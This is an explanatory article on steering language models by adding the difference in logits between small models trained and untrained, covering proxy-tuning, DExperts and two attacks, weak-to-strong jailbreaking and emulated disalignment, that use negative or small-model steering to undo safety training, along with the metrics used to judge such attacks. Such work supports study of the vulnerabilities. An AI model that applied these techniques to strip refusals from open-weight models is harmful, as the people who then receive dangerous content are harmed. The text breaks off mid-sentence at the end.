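# Steering large aligned language models with the output probabilities of small unaligned ones

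## How a language model chooses words and what safety training changes

Safety training makes a language model decline harmful requests by changing the probabilities with which it picks its next word. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can change those probabilities again. Two published attacks do this without altering the model. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small unsafe model to steer a large safe one. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reverses safety training by comparing a model from before the training with one from after it.

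### Tokens, logits and sampling

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the fixed list of tokens a model can use is its vocabulary. Llama 2, an older model on which both groups tested their attacks, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a score called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

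$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with a four-word vocabulary and the opening "So long and thanks for". The table gives the textbook's numbers, along with log-probabilities calculated from them.

| Next word | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
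|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | −1.11 | 0.32 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | −1.91 | 0.07 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | −2.51 | 0.02 |

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. It equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token (here about 2.01), so "all" leads "the" by 0.3 in both columns. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax divides it out. Adding a number $c$ to only one token's logit multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by $e^c$.

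To produce text, software has to pick one token from the distribution. Always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) gives repetitive prose, so most systems draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. But the many rare tokens together hold enough probability for odd ones to turn up regularly, so systems usually reshape the distribution before drawing. Dividing the logits by a "temperature" below 1 favours the likely tokens, as the last column shows, and top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable ones. Whoever runs the model chooses these settings, which are not part of the model itself.

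The chosen token then joins the text, and the network computes a fresh distribution for the next position. In the textbook's example, once "all" is in place the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor for each token,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the response so far. In logarithms the product becomes a sum. Since each factor depends on all the tokens before it, a different choice at the first position can change every distribution after it. A response that opens with "Sure" continues very differently from one that opens with "Sorry".

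### Base and aligned models

A base model is trained only to predict text, mostly from the web, so it continues a question as it would any other text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about Jeb Bush, a gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, outputs Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

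That further training comes in stages. In instruction tuning the model learns to predict, token by token, the responses in a large collection of instructions and answers. Some of those answers are refusals: Jurafsky and Martin reproduce one in which the request is for another person's social security number and the model answer begins with an apology. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the first while lowering that of the second. For a harmful request the chosen response is typically the one that declines. An aligned model is one that has gone through training of this kind, so that it is helpful in general and refuses harmful requests. (Zhou and colleagues use "pre-trained" for any model without safety training, which in their experiments includes Alpaca, a model that already follows instructions.)

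Safety training makes refusals more probable, but it doesn't add a separate mechanism for refusing. The aligned model still computes a logit for every token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a response to some harmful request could open only with the token "Sorry" or "Sure". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the aligned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The aligned model is unlikely to comply, but with ordinary random sampling about one in ten of its responses still starts with "Sure".

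The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far apart two such distributions are. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

With the aligned model as $P$ and the base model as $Q$, the sum is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.7)$, or 0.989 − 0.195 = 0.794. If the base model had given "Sorry" a probability of 0.8, the divergence would be only 0.037, and for identical distributions it is zero. The order of the models matters, since swapping them in the first example gives 1.03. Researchers use the divergence to compare models position by position through a response, and as a penalty during preference training to keep the new model from drifting too far from the old one. The logarithm inside the sum is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for one token, and both attacks are built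 on that difference.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker can do. Here the attacker runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on their own hardware. At every step they can read the scores for the whole vocabulary and change them before drawing a token. They do not change the weights.

Zhao and colleagues call this white-box access and consider it realistic for models such as Llama and Mistral. The developer can do little at this point. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that controls on inputs and outputs cannot restrict people who have the model itself, while the provider of a closed model can limit or withdraw access. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes safeguards on open-weight models as much easier to remove, and warns that malicious users can then build on the models without oversight.

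Most jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's refusals, work through the prompt. The attacker rewords the request, wraps it in fiction, translates it, or has a program search for a string of characters that makes the model comply. Many of these attacks don't need access to the weights, so they also threaten closed models, but the automated searches can be slow. Zhao and colleagues estimate that optimising a prompt takes roughly 1,000 forward passes, in which the network computes its outputs, and 100 backward passes, which calculate how a change in each number in the computation would affect those outputs. They count one forward pass and no backward passes for their own attack, but "one" has to mean one run of generation, since every token needs its own forward pass.

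A fine-tuning attack changes a model's weights by training the model further on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The attack needs little data. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten examples, costing less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, were enough to compromise safety training. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 examples can undo even the techniques developers designed to make open-weight models resist such tampering.

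Fine-tuning a large model is demanding because of the size of the model rather than the amount of data. Generating text requires enough memory for the weights and some working space. Full fine-tuning adds a backward pass that computes the direction in which to adjust each weight, called its gradient. The machine must hold those gradients, the intermediate results of the forward pass and, with the usual optimisers, two running averages per weight. Hardware that can only just run a 70-billion-parameter model therefore cannot fine-tune all of it. This difference is the main practical argument for Zhao and colleagues' method, but it is easy to overstate. Training a small set of added weights needs far less memory, and a fine-tuning service supplies the hardware. Attacks without gradients still require the least from the attacker. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple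 Attacks* (2026), which examines two other attacks of this type, argues that attackers are likely to try them before fine-tuning.

### How researchers measure harm

The main measure is usually the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. This rate depends heavily on what counts as an answer.

The simplest test counts a response as a successful attack if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. Zhao and colleagues compute their success rates this way. The list in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI", but also "As an", so a compliant answer containing "As an example" would be counted as a refusal. The opposite error, counting a failed attack as a success, is probably more common. It happens when a model declines in unusual words, changes the subject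 or produces nonsense. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 phrases and also requires at least ten characters of text, which excludes little besides empty replies.

Zhao and colleagues' own tables show how much this matters. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, the phrase test gives Llama 2 70B a success rate of 0.2% before any attack and gives InternLM 20B, supposedly also a safe model, 92.1%. InternLM may hardly refuse, or it may refuse in phrases missing from the list. GPT-4 rates its responses at 3.37 on average on a five-point scale of harm, which suggests that it hardly refuses. In either case, an attack on InternLM has almost no room to raise the rate. For Llama 2 70B, the two measures disagree after an attack that only searches for the best top-k setting. The phrase test gives a success rate of 61.9%,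 but GPT-4 rates the responses at 1.13 on average, so most of the "successes" evidently contained little of use to anybody.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a still larger gap. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 AdvBench requests each. Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by phrase matching, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model graded the answers against a rubric. They read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

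A reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences between responses, gives a graded score instead of a yes or no. Zhao and colleagues flip the sign of this score to get a "Harm Score", which distinguishes a detailed harmful answer from a vague one better than a phrase list can. But people also dislike responses that are rude, wrong or garbled, so a response can score high without being dangerous, and the scale has no natural threshold for harm.

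Zhou and colleagues rely on two classifiers. OpenAI-Moderation examines the response alone, and Llama-Guard examines it together with the request. On one set of harmful queries, for example, OpenAI-Moderation flagged 17.0% of the responses from the Llama-1 base model with a malicious system prompt, while Llama-Guard flagged 44.7%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) explains that a classifier for toxic content is a weak substitute for a test of compliance, because offensive text may not answer the request and dangerous instructions may be polite. Zhou and colleagues' harmful rates therefore measure something different from Zhao and colleagues' success rates, and the percentages are not directly comparable.

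Rubrics try to capture whether an answer would actually help someone do harm. The best known is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced after finding that earlier methods considerably overstated the effect of jailbreaks compared with human judgement. Part of the reason, they found, is that jailbreaks which get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable. A grader first decides whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), then rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

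$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness scores 0.625, which would count as a success under Nguyen and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. Everything below still depends on the grader, which is usually another language model.

Mu compared six evaluators with human labels. On a set of 400 responses, StrongREJECT matched the human labels 89.5% of the time. JADES, which splits each request into sub-questions, did best, at 92.3%. The same team made JADES and this dataset, but JADES also came first on a second dataset. Asking a language model for a single overall verdict worked less well. On the second dataset, which excluded outright refusals, about a third of the responses that one such judge, JailbreakBench's, counted as successes were failures according to the human labels.

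The number of attempts also matters, whichever judge is used. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B by sending each of the 50 requests 100 times, unaltered, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. Every request succeeded at least once when judged by phrase matching, and half did when judged by the rubric. Some of that half may be grading error, because picking the worst of 100 responses also picks out the grader's worst mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that safety training makes unsafe responses less likely but does not reliably rule them out, much as in the example of "Sorry" and "Sure".

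## Transferring the effect of training by adding log-probabilities

Anyone with copies of a model from before and after some training can calculate how the training changed the probability of each token, then apply that change to a different model. If the first model is small and the second is large, the large one behaves roughly as if it had received the same training, though its weights are unchanged. Researchers developed this technique between 2021 and 2024 to make text less toxic and models more helpful, and both attacks reuse it.

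### The formula

The calculation involves three models. The target model is usually the large one. The other two are versions of one small model, from before and after the training. At every step all three read the same text and compute logits over the same vocabulary. Write $u$ for the target's logits, $u^-$ for those of the small model before training and $u^+$ for those of the small model after it. The next token then comes from the distribution

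$$\tilde{P} = \text{softmax}\big(u + \alpha\,(u^{+} - u^{-})\big)$$

The user chooses the steering strength $\alpha$. At 0 the target is unchanged, and at 1 it receives the small model's change at its original size. Values above 1 amplify the change, and negative values push the target in the opposite direction.

Because softmax is exponential, adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities. For each token $i$, the formula is therefore the same as

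$$\tilde{P}_i = \frac{P_i \left(P_i^{+}/P_i^{-}\right)^{\alpha}}{\sum_j P_j \left(P_j^{+}/P_j^{-}\right)^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this multiplies the target's probability for each token by the factor by which training changed the small model's probability for that token, then rescales the products to sum to one. Using log-probabilities instead of logits gives the same result.

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The table below follows that example, with invented numbers and London as the wrong answer.

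| Next token | Large base model | Small base model | Small trained model | Trained ÷ base | Large × ratio | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| London | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 1955 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

After training, the small model answers a "where" question with a place, but it ranks London, the wrong city, above the right one. The large base model ranks the right city above London, but it often gives a year instead. The small model already favored London before training, so that error cancels out of the ratio, and only the shift toward places transfers to the large model. Setting $\alpha$ to 2 would lower the probability of "1955" further, to 0.002.

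### From toxic text to general fine-tuning

The formula comes from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021). *DExperts* used it to make the 2019 language model GPT-2 produce less toxic text. In that version, both steering models had extra training. The "expert" was trained on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the "anti-expert" on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic.

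They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Without steering, GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the prompts, according to an automatic classifier. Steering with $\alpha = 2$ reduced this to 12.8%, and to 11.8% when the expert and anti-expert were smaller than the target. Generating from the expert alone gave 46.4%, so most of the effect came from the contrast between the two models. But when human raters compared single continuations, they judged the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than the reverse, probably because most continuations of a harmless prompt aren't toxic.

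Training the steering models on about 650 toxic comments for three minutes on one GPU was enough to match the best competing method. Steering also worked on a closed model, a version of GPT-3. Although OpenAI's interface provided log-probabilities for only the top 100 tokens, steering cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained an expert on positive film reviews and an anti-expert on negative ones, and could steer sentiment in either direction by changing the sign of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 3.2$, the share of positive continuations of neutral prompts rose from 50% to 94%, and with $\alpha = -3.2$ it fell to 4%. They acknowledged that people could use the technique to generate hateful text automatically.

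*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) used only two models. It subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from a large one's and chose the tokens with the greatest difference. Faults such as repetition are worse in small models, so the subtraction favours what the large model does better. Human raters judging coherence preferred the results 2.6 times as often as those of a standard sampling method.

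This work also showed that a probability ratio can be high for a token that neither model would realistically produce. In one example, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the small model gave it 8 in a hundred trillion. The ratio, about 37,500, was the highest of any token. Li and colleagues therefore considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's most likely token. *DExperts* similarly discards the target model's unlikely tokens before adding the difference.

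Mitchell and colleagues also combined three models, to find out what a model gains from pretraining (learning to predict text) and what it gains from fine-tuning. Normally, a model is the same size in both stages. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, let them scale up one stage at a time by adding a small model's fine-tuning difference to a large base model, or a large model's difference to a small base model. They tested it on three families of models, using base models of up to 180 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 score the responses.

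Adding a small model's fine-tuning difference to a large base model achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that separates a small fine-tuned model from a large one. Adding a large model's fine-tuning difference to a small base model did more for helpfulness. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that scale in pretraining mostly adds factuality, while scale in fine-tuning mostly adds helpfulness. This conclusion depends on GPT-4's judgement. GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error, but when the team examined 30 of the disagreements, they found GPT-4 right in 77% of them. That check did not cover helpfulness, which GPT-4 scored by estimating whether a critical user would be satisfied.

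They also fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness, then mixed the two differences in varying proportions while generating text. The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness shifted smoothly without further training. This was a research tool for adjusting a model, but it also let the person running the model, rather than its developer, decide how harmless it should be.

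### How close steering comes to real fine-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, measured how well the formula substitutes for fine-tuning. The lead author was the same as for *DExperts*. They called the method proxy-tuning and left out $\alpha$, which amounts to setting it to 1. The steering pair was Llama 2 7B Chat, an aligned model, and Llama 2 7B, its base model. The targets were the base models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta had also released chat versions of both, so the team could compare the steered models with the real thing. These are the results at 70B, in percent:

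| Test | 7B Chat alone | 70B base | 70B steered | 70B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm: win rate on open-ended instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM: accuracy on maths word problems | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen: toxic responses (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA: multiple-choice accuracy | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA: open answers both true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

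Liu and colleagues found that steering closed an average of 91.1% of the performance gap between the base model and the chat model at 13B, and 88.1% at 70B.

These averages combine very different results. The same calculation on the table's figures gives only 53% for maths but 121% for open answers on TruthfulQA, where the steered model beat the real chat model. Much of the gap is also easy to close because a base model follows instructions so badly, and the 7B chat model closes most of it alone. The steered 70B model scored nine points higher than the 7B chat model on maths and three to six points higher on AlpacaFarm and the two TruthfulQA tests.

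The important result for safety training is on ToxiGen, whose prompts list hateful statements about a group of people that the model should not continue. The base models gave toxic responses to 70.4% of prompts at 13B and 67.4% at 70B. Steering reduced these rates to 0.1% and 0%, so on this test the safety behaviour of a 7B model carried over almost completely to a model ten times its size. If a small pair of models can give a large model this behaviour, a pair that differs in the opposite direction might remove it.

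Skill at programming transferred less well. Here the small trained model was a version of Llama 2 7B that had further training on code. Steering raised the 70B model's score on one set of Python problems from 62.0% to 70.7%, but the small code model scored 68.9% by itself, and the large code model scored 89.2%. On a second set the steered model did worse than the small one, with 50.6% against 53.6%. Liu and colleagues explain this by regrouping the formula:

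$$u^{+} + (u - u^{-})$$

In this form, it is the small code model's log-probabilities plus the difference between those of a large and a small base model, much as in contrastive decoding. The difference represents what general pretraining adds at a larger scale, which they suggest is of little use to a model already specialised in code.

Fine-tuning for a single task transferred better, closing 86.9% of the gap at 70B across trivia questions and maths problems. The maths data put the final answer after four hash signs. Only the small model was fine-tuned on this format, but more than 99.7% of the steered models' answers followed it. Steering can therefore make a token the most likely choice even when the target model would almost never have produced it.

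### Which tokens change most

Liu and colleagues also examined where steering made a difference by comparing the steered and unsteered probabilities of each token the steered 13B model chose. In the equations of the maths answers, steering raised the probability by an average of 0.131 for tokens to the left of the equals sign, which set out the calculation, and by 0.056 for tokens to the right, where only one value is correct.

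On TruthfulQA, which asks misleading questions, the tokens that gained most were stylistic, such as "common" in "is a common myth" and "provide" in "I cannot provide". The team took this as evidence that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style rather than knowledge.

Mitchell and colleagues compared the steered model with the small fine-tuned model instead of the large base model, so the difference came from the extra pretraining. In their example, an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, most tokens hardly changed, but one of the few that did was a digit in the calorie count. One answer is weak evidence, but it fits their finding that scaling up pretraining adds factual knowledge.

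Because so few tokens changed, the small fine-tuned model could draft several tokens at a time for the larger combination to check. This made generation about 2.5 times as fast without changing the output.

As $\alpha$ increased from 0.2 to 2.0, the steered model's answers on TruthfulQA became steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at 0.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often. If so, the small pair transfers a tendency to refuse, among other things.

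### Reasoning training since 2025

Since 2025, a major use of the formula has been to transfer reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length, check its steps and try alternatives. This training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts and is trained to make the successful ones more likely. Because this takes a lot of compute for a large model, researchers have tried training a small model instead and applying the resulting change to the large one.

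Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, did this with the Qwen2.5 family. They first took solutions written by a 32B model trained with reinforcement learning and fed them to its base model one token at a time. The base model's most likely next token matched the solution 95% of the time. The exceptions were mostly places where the trained model checked its work, corrected itself or changed its approach. Because the training changed so few choices, its effect seemed a good candidate for transfer.

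Adding the log-probability difference from a 14B pair raised the 32B base model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 68.6% to 80.7%. Training the 32B model itself with reinforcement learning gave 81.3%. The gap was wider on the harder problems of AIME 2024, where the steered model scored 18.3% and the trained one 27.6%.

Larger pairs recovered more of the benefit of training. Across six maths tests, the 14B pair recovered 84.8% of the benefit of training the 32B model, and a 7B pair recovered 63.4%. A 1.5B pair recovered about 27%, calculated from the reported accuracies, but it was at a disadvantage because it had been trained with a different prompt format.

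*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with another very small pair. The 1.5B reasoning model in the pair had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Using the pair to steer a 32B model raised its average score on six tests of maths, science and programming by a relative 21.5%. This closed 30% of the gap to a 32B model that was itself trained on 800,000 examples. Generation slowed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second because the software ran the three models one after another.

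Reasoning ability therefore seems to transfer less completely than a chat model's style or its avoidance of toxic text, at least when the small pair is much smaller than the target. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and tests, but the same pattern appears within a single experiment in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, where steering removed all the toxic responses but closed only half of the gap in maths. This matters for attacks because an attacker who wants a capable model to stop refusing needs to transfer only the willingness to answer.

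*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) adapts the idea to flow models, which turn random noise into images or other data step by step. Other work from 2026 uses the difference between the two small models' log-probabilities to train the large model, so that only the large model has to run afterwards. Unlike the attacks, this training changes the large model's weights, but it provides some of the best evidence about what the difference contains.

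Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, used a 1.5B model that scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning to train a 7B model that initially scored 56.7%. Training the 7B model to imitate the small one lowered its score to about 50%, but training it on the difference between the small model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning raised its score to 63.1%. A weak model can therefore improve a stronger one, provided that the stronger one learns the change produced by reinforcement learning instead of imitating the weak model. Feng and colleagues caution that the difference becomes unreliable on text unlike anything either version of the small model would write, which resembles the "NetMessage" problem.

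In *Proxy OPD*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether training changes a small model in the same way as a large one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on maths problems, then compared the changes in the two models' log-probabilities on each token of 2,048 responses. Within a typical response, the correlation between these changes was 0.637, where 1 is the maximum. It was only 0.319 when they compared the ranks of the changes instead of their values, which keeps a few large changes from dominating the result. The changes in the two models are probably most similar on the few tokens that training affects a lot, and much less similar on the rest.

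## Why the addition imitates fine-tuning, and where the imitation fails

Reinforcement learning provides a justification for the formula. Developers often describe preference training as a trade-off between earning a high reward and staying close to the original model. This trade-off has an exact solution, which makes it possible to work out, from the models before and after training, a reward that would explain the change. That reward can then be applied to another model, at another strength or with its sign reversed. The mathematics is exact for whole responses, but real systems choose one token at a time and often take the reward from a smaller model, so they only approximate fine-tuning.

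### From a reward to a model and back

Suppose a reward function $r(x,y)$ gives a score to every response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A model trained only to maximise the score would end up always giving the top-scoring response, which might be gibberish that exploits a flaw in the scoring. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $P^-$. Training then looks for the distribution $Q$ that maximises

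$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P^-)$$

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from $Q$. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of divergence.

To find the best $Q$, define a new distribution by multiplying the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling:

$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{P^-(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} P^-(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

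The KL divergence is itself an average of log-probability differences, so both terms of the objective fit into one average. Rearranging it gives

$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P^*)$$

$Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $Q$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best $Q$ is $P^*$.

Now call the trained model $P^+$ and assume that training found this optimum. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

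$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{P^+(y \mid x)}{P^-(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare responses. Researchers call the remaining term, the log-probability difference multiplied by $\beta$, the implicit reward. In the earlier example, training raised the probability of "Sorry" from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowered that of "Sure" from 0.7 to 0.1, so their implicit rewards at $\beta = 1$ are $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and $\ln(1/7) \approx -1.95$.

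The training need not have involved a reward, because any fine-tuned model is the optimum for some reward, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. If the reward is defined as $\ln(P^+/P^-)$ and $\beta = 1$, the starting model's probabilities cancel in the formula for $P^*$, leaving $P^+$. The team could therefore include Vicuna, a chat model that learned by imitating shared ChatGPT conversations. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) adds that fine-tuned models and rewards match one-to-one once a convention fixes the free constant.

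The same algebra would work for two unrelated models, so this generality doesn't show that the implicit reward measures what the developers wanted. The reward includes everything that changed, such as tone, length and formatting. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it tracks safety by scoring safe and harmful answers to the same harmful requests. In the low-scoring part of the range, which is the part they plotted, the implicit rewards of all their model pairs were higher for the safe answers.

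Steering a large model with a small pair keeps the small pair's reward but replaces the starting model in the penalty with the large base model $P$. The same steps then give a distribution proportional to $P \cdot (P^+/P^-)$, which is the steering formula with $\alpha = 1$, applied to whole responses.

### Changing the strength after training

Choosing $\beta$ is difficult. If it is too high the model barely changes, and if it is too low the model starts to exploit the reward. Developers normally train several versions and compare them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to approximate the other versions from one trained model (the lead author is not the Liu of proxy-tuning). Multiplying the reward by $\alpha$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $\alpha$, so the model that training would have produced at penalty $\beta/\alpha$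 is

$$P_\alpha \propto P^- \left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{\alpha} = (P^-)^{1-\alpha}\,(P^+)^{\alpha}$$

In logits, this is $(1-\alpha)u^- + \alpha u^+$, a weighted average of the two models when $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Here is the "Sorry" and "Sure" example at several strengths, supposing that each response is only one token long:

| α | Training it imitates | "Sorry" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
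| 0 | None | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | Penalty of 2β | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 1 | The actual training | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Penalty of β/2 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| −1 | Penalty of β, reward reversed | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Although a negative $\alpha$ doesn't correspond to any ordinary penalty, it imitates training that rewards whatever the real training punished while still penalizing divergence from the base model. At $\alpha = -1$, the formula becomes the square of the base model's probability divided by the aligned model's probability. Zhou and colleagues derived their attack this way. They put the minus sign in the formula and write the strength as a positive number, so their 1 corresponds to −1 in the table.

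Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, also reversed a reward. They trained one copy of Alpaca 7B to give better answers and another to give safer ones, then combined their log-probabilities with weights that summed to one. With all the weight on the first model, a reward model scored the responses at −8.26 for harmlessness. Giving the safer model a weight of −1 lowered the score to −11.96, and a weight of −4 lowered it to −14.88. The helpfulness score never fell below its starting level. Applying the same weights to the models' parameters instead of their outputs produced a single repeated word. Shi and colleagues concluded that nobody needs to train an unsafe model specially, because a model trained for a reward has also learned the opposite of that reward.

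For positive strengths, Liu and colleagues could compare the imitation with real retraining. In a simple test, they rewarded a small summarisation model only for keeping its summaries between 40 and 50 tokens long. The steered and retrained models earned similar rewards at each strength and wrote summaries of similar length. They then trained a larger model on human preferences between summaries and varied $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 10. A language model judged summaries of 1,000 texts, and the steered and retrained models won about equally often against the starting model, even when $\alpha$ was above 1. But at high $\alpha$ a gap grew between the two in how often they gave the higher average log-probability to the summary that people preferred.

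The method was also tried on Zephyr 7B, a public chat model, with a question about making a fake credit card. At $\alpha = 0$ the model gave steps. At 1/6 it wrote that it did not condone crime but offered a general overview, and at 1 it advised against making the card. At 10 the output still contained a warning, but words ran together and the text began to lose coherence.

Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training one model to match the mixed distribution at each token.

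### Whole responses and single tokens

Sampling exactly from these distributions would require $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. All the methods described so far therefore apply the formula to one token at a time and rescale the probabilities at each step, which can give a different result from applying it to whole responses.

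Suppose a model can produce only three responses: A followed by x, A followed by y, or B alone. The table shows the training reversed with $\alpha = -1$.

| Response | Base | Aligned | Base² ÷ aligned | Exact reversal | Per-token reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.208 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Ay | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.417 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The exact reversal divides the weights in the fourth column by their sum, 1.25. The per-token version starts with the first token. The base model gives A and B 0.5 each, and the aligned model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Squaring the base probabilities and dividing by the aligned ones gives weights of 0.625 and 0.417, which rescale to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. After A, the base model gives x and y 0.5 each, and the aligned model gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The same calculation gives weights of 0.333 and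 1, which rescale to 0.25 and 0.75. The per-token version therefore gives Ay a probability of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, compared with 0.50 under the exact reversal.

The exact version opens with A two times in three, because most of what training suppressed comes after A. The per-token version can't use that information when it picks the first token. The weights after A add up to 1.333, and rescaling them to one discards their total. This loss occurs only after A, because nothing follows B.

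At negative $\alpha$, the sum of the weights is always at least one, and it tends to grow as the two models disagree more about what comes next. Per-token reversal therefore gives too little probability to openings whose continuations training changed most. If training had changed only the first token's probabilities, every later sum would be one and the per-token version would be exact. It is also exact for a single pair of models at $\alpha = 1$, where it reproduces the trained model.

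Most recent work on this problem concerns one model rather than two. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) aims to make a base model favour responses to which it already assigns high probability, by raising the probability of each whole response to a power and rescaling. The paper proves that sampling at a low temperature, which raises each token's probability to the same power, gives a different distribution. Low-temperature sampling favours tokens with many moderately likely continuations over tokens with a few very likely ones.

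Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derived the exact size of the gap. For a power $k$ greater than 1 and two candidate tokens $a$ and $b$, the per-token odds of $a$ against $b$ need to be multiplied by

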